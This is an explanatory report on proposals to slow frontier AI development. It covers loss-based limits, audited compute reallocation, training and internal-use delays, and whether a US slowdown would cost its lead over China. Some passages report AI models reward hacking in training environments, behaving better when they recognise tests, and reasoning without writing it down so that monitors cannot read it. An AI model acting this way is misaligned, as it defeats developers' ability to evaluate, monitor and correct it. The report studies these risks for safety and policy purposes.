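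*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay by Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. According to 机器之心, it reached 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that nobody could have predicted this from the loss. He expects similarly important abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

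Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

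A limit on loss solves the main problem with a limit on FLOP, which is that governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. Loss falls as effective compute rises, whether from more chips or better algorithms, so the limit on loss could stay the same. This limit would also apply equally to research by people and by AI. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, when they may not yet know what the model can do.

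There may not be much time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would take about one and a half years to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half to reach 0.68. The newer rate is estimated from only a few models. Zvi Mowshowitz also reports a concern on his blog, thezvi, that the sudden change is partly a measurement error, though he doubts it.

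Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because companies test them on different text and split it into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing one of its models on OpenAI's data, with permission, using the same method of forming tokens, and measured a loss of 0.819. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief suggests measuring the bits of information needed per byte of text. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.8 per token, but one's tokens average four bytes and the other's average five. The first needs 0.29 bits per byte and the second 0.23, so the second is the better predictor.

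### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own losses and arguing that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
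| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. If Anthropic's index has roughly the same scale as the public one, a developer would need about 30 times as much training compute to gain 22 points without better methods. OpenAI gained them mainly through reinforcement learning, which came after the stage at which the loss was measured and so couldn't affect it. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

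Anthropic's models also improved while their loss stayed the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test data, but their scores were 130, 133 and 140.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Loss still seems informative about models with similar later training. For example, GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model.

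Kaplan also thinks developers could easily manipulate the measure. A company close to the limit could change the last part of pre-training so that the loss looks worse, then recover the lost quality during reinforcement learning. This would barely hurt its business, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Lowering its score on a capability index would be harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. The risk of manipulation seems to be the strongest objection to a binding limit, because the measure could become less reliable as soon as the limit mattered.

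A limit on pre-training might also push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers intended. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, Anthropic's smallest recent model scored 3.19, its largest scored 2.67, and two models of intermediate size scored in between. This is only weak evidence that smaller models behave worse, because it covers four models from one company. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise a test, so it may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested.

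OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan agrees that this is happening but expects the AI systems that monitor models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against using loss as the only limit, but Pachocki didn't propose that. In his essay, he acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering loss, and he calls for other measurements too. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

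A capability index would measure the gains from reinforcement learning, but only after the developer had made the model. It also depends on tests that the model might recognise. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that outside testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. A developer using both measures would get an early but incomplete warning from the loss, then a fuller one from the index.

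### Moving compute out of capabilities research

A limit on a company's research compute works only if outsiders can check it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes a method for doing so. In the paper's example, a company that normally uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research reduces this to 20%. The share that serves customers rises to 51%, so the public can use existing models more while the company develops new ones more slowly.

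The company first records every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the user who started the job, and the code or model involved. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-hours, because newer chips do more computation per hour. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into categories, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.

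Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments, the production of training data, and internal use of AI to support either. Their example of a company without a limit shows how the total is put together:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
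| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows make up the 66%. The company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the records. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, for example by making the breakdown part of a company's financial disclosures.

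The designers don't consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have a strong reason to cheat. With additional auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admitted. That would still be far below 66%. The 6% figure is the designers' own estimate, and no company has yet tested the system under a real limit.

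The example limits the share of compute rather than the amount. The supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the company's stock grows that fast, 20% of its chips will provide as much compute after one year as 66% does now. A lasting slowdown would therefore need a falling share or a fixed number of chip-hours.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, prefer a similar approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* but would not use it yet. Governments would first decide when automated AI research becomes dangerous enough to justify action. If a company passed that point, governments would give it incentives to move resources to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they expect their approach to be impossible without preparation.

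### Delaying training, internal use and release

The effect of a delay depends on what the company delays. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

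Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company's October share prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

Delaying Anthropic's training run by six weeks probably has little effect on capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use what they discover in that time. The delay may still be worthwhile if the new security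 prevents a theft.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, although it may use the model for safety and security work during that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recommends that legislation limit the speed of AI-driven research, and suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Unlike a single postponement, a waiting period applies to each new model and directly slows the feedback loop. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, all of which are very uncertain.

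| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

For the longer period, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company could weaken the rule by releasing many minor updates that each fall short of a "frontier" advance, or by describing capabilities research as safety work. Embedded assessors could check for both if they can see how employees use the newest models.

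Delaying a model's public release gives its developer time to find dangerous abilities and add safeguards, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because the developer can still use the model for research. A delay could even speed up research, since the chips that would have served the model to customers are free for other work. A government might reasonably delay release to prevent misuse by customers, but to prevent a software-only intelligence explosion it would have to restrict training or internal use.

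### Whether a country that slows alone loses its lead

Companies are reluctant to slow down alone because their rivals are close behind. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so losing six weeks is a substantial sacrifice. OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was very good at hacking, according to Rodriguez. But its 2025 safety framework says it may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. National legislation would remove this problem within one country, but the objection would then be that China would overtake the United States.

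The strongest form of the objection is that if the United States slowed down alone, it could lose its lead without making the world any safer. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months and concludes that every month counts. If American companies slowed down for longer than their lead, the most powerful models would come from Chinese companies that had not accepted the same limits. A permanent slowdown would eventually use up a lead of any size. If the United States went at half speed and China kept its present pace, a nine-month lead would last 18 months.

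ChinaTalk tested this objection in a December 2026 analysis and concluded that the leader can slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. The main reason is that Chinese companies, which would be 13 or 14 months behind without American help, have less to learn from when the leader slows down.

ChinaTalk first considers limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI for research. It expects these to reduce the United States' lead significantly but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. In Dean and Larsen's example, reducing research compute from 66% to 20% of the total shrinks an advantage of 16 to 1 to about 5 to 1, which shortens the lead by roughly 5.6 months under the Institute for Progress formula. If the true American lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, a little over three would remain.

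That calculation probably overstates the loss, because it assumes that Chinese companies would keep getting the same help from American models, even though a company that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Without that help, a 5 to 1 compute advantage would by itself give a lead of about seven months. The true lead should be between three and seven months, if the compute ratio is right and both countries have equally good algorithms. A single cut of this size therefore looks tolerable, but repeated cuts would not be.

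In ChinaTalk's other case, American companies wait an extra six months before releasing their models. If this doesn't affect Chinese progress, the true lead stays at nine months, but the gap between publicly available models shrinks from seven months to one. If Chinese companies lose much of the help they now get from recent American models, the true lead could grow towards 13 or 14 months. ChinaTalk therefore thinks release delays would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it. American companies would lose some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

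The case for delaying releases is weaker if Chinese companies get most of their help from theft, hiring and bought training materials, which a delay would not stop. Delays also leave the public knowing less about what the leading companies have, so their lead could seem to have almost vanished even if it had grown. Politicians might then demand that companies go faster.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any US lead over China would seem large enough to justify slowing down. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead first, but none could say how far. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that when judging the lead, people also count China's supposed advantages in other areas, many of which matter little for frontier models. If so, better estimates of the lead may not change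 many minds.

The size of the American lead over China also limits how much slowing alone can achieve. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay development by at most about five months, which fits within a nine-month lead even if China doesn't slow down. But he thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and no plausible American lead is that long. He thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause on other countries, it might last a couple of years.
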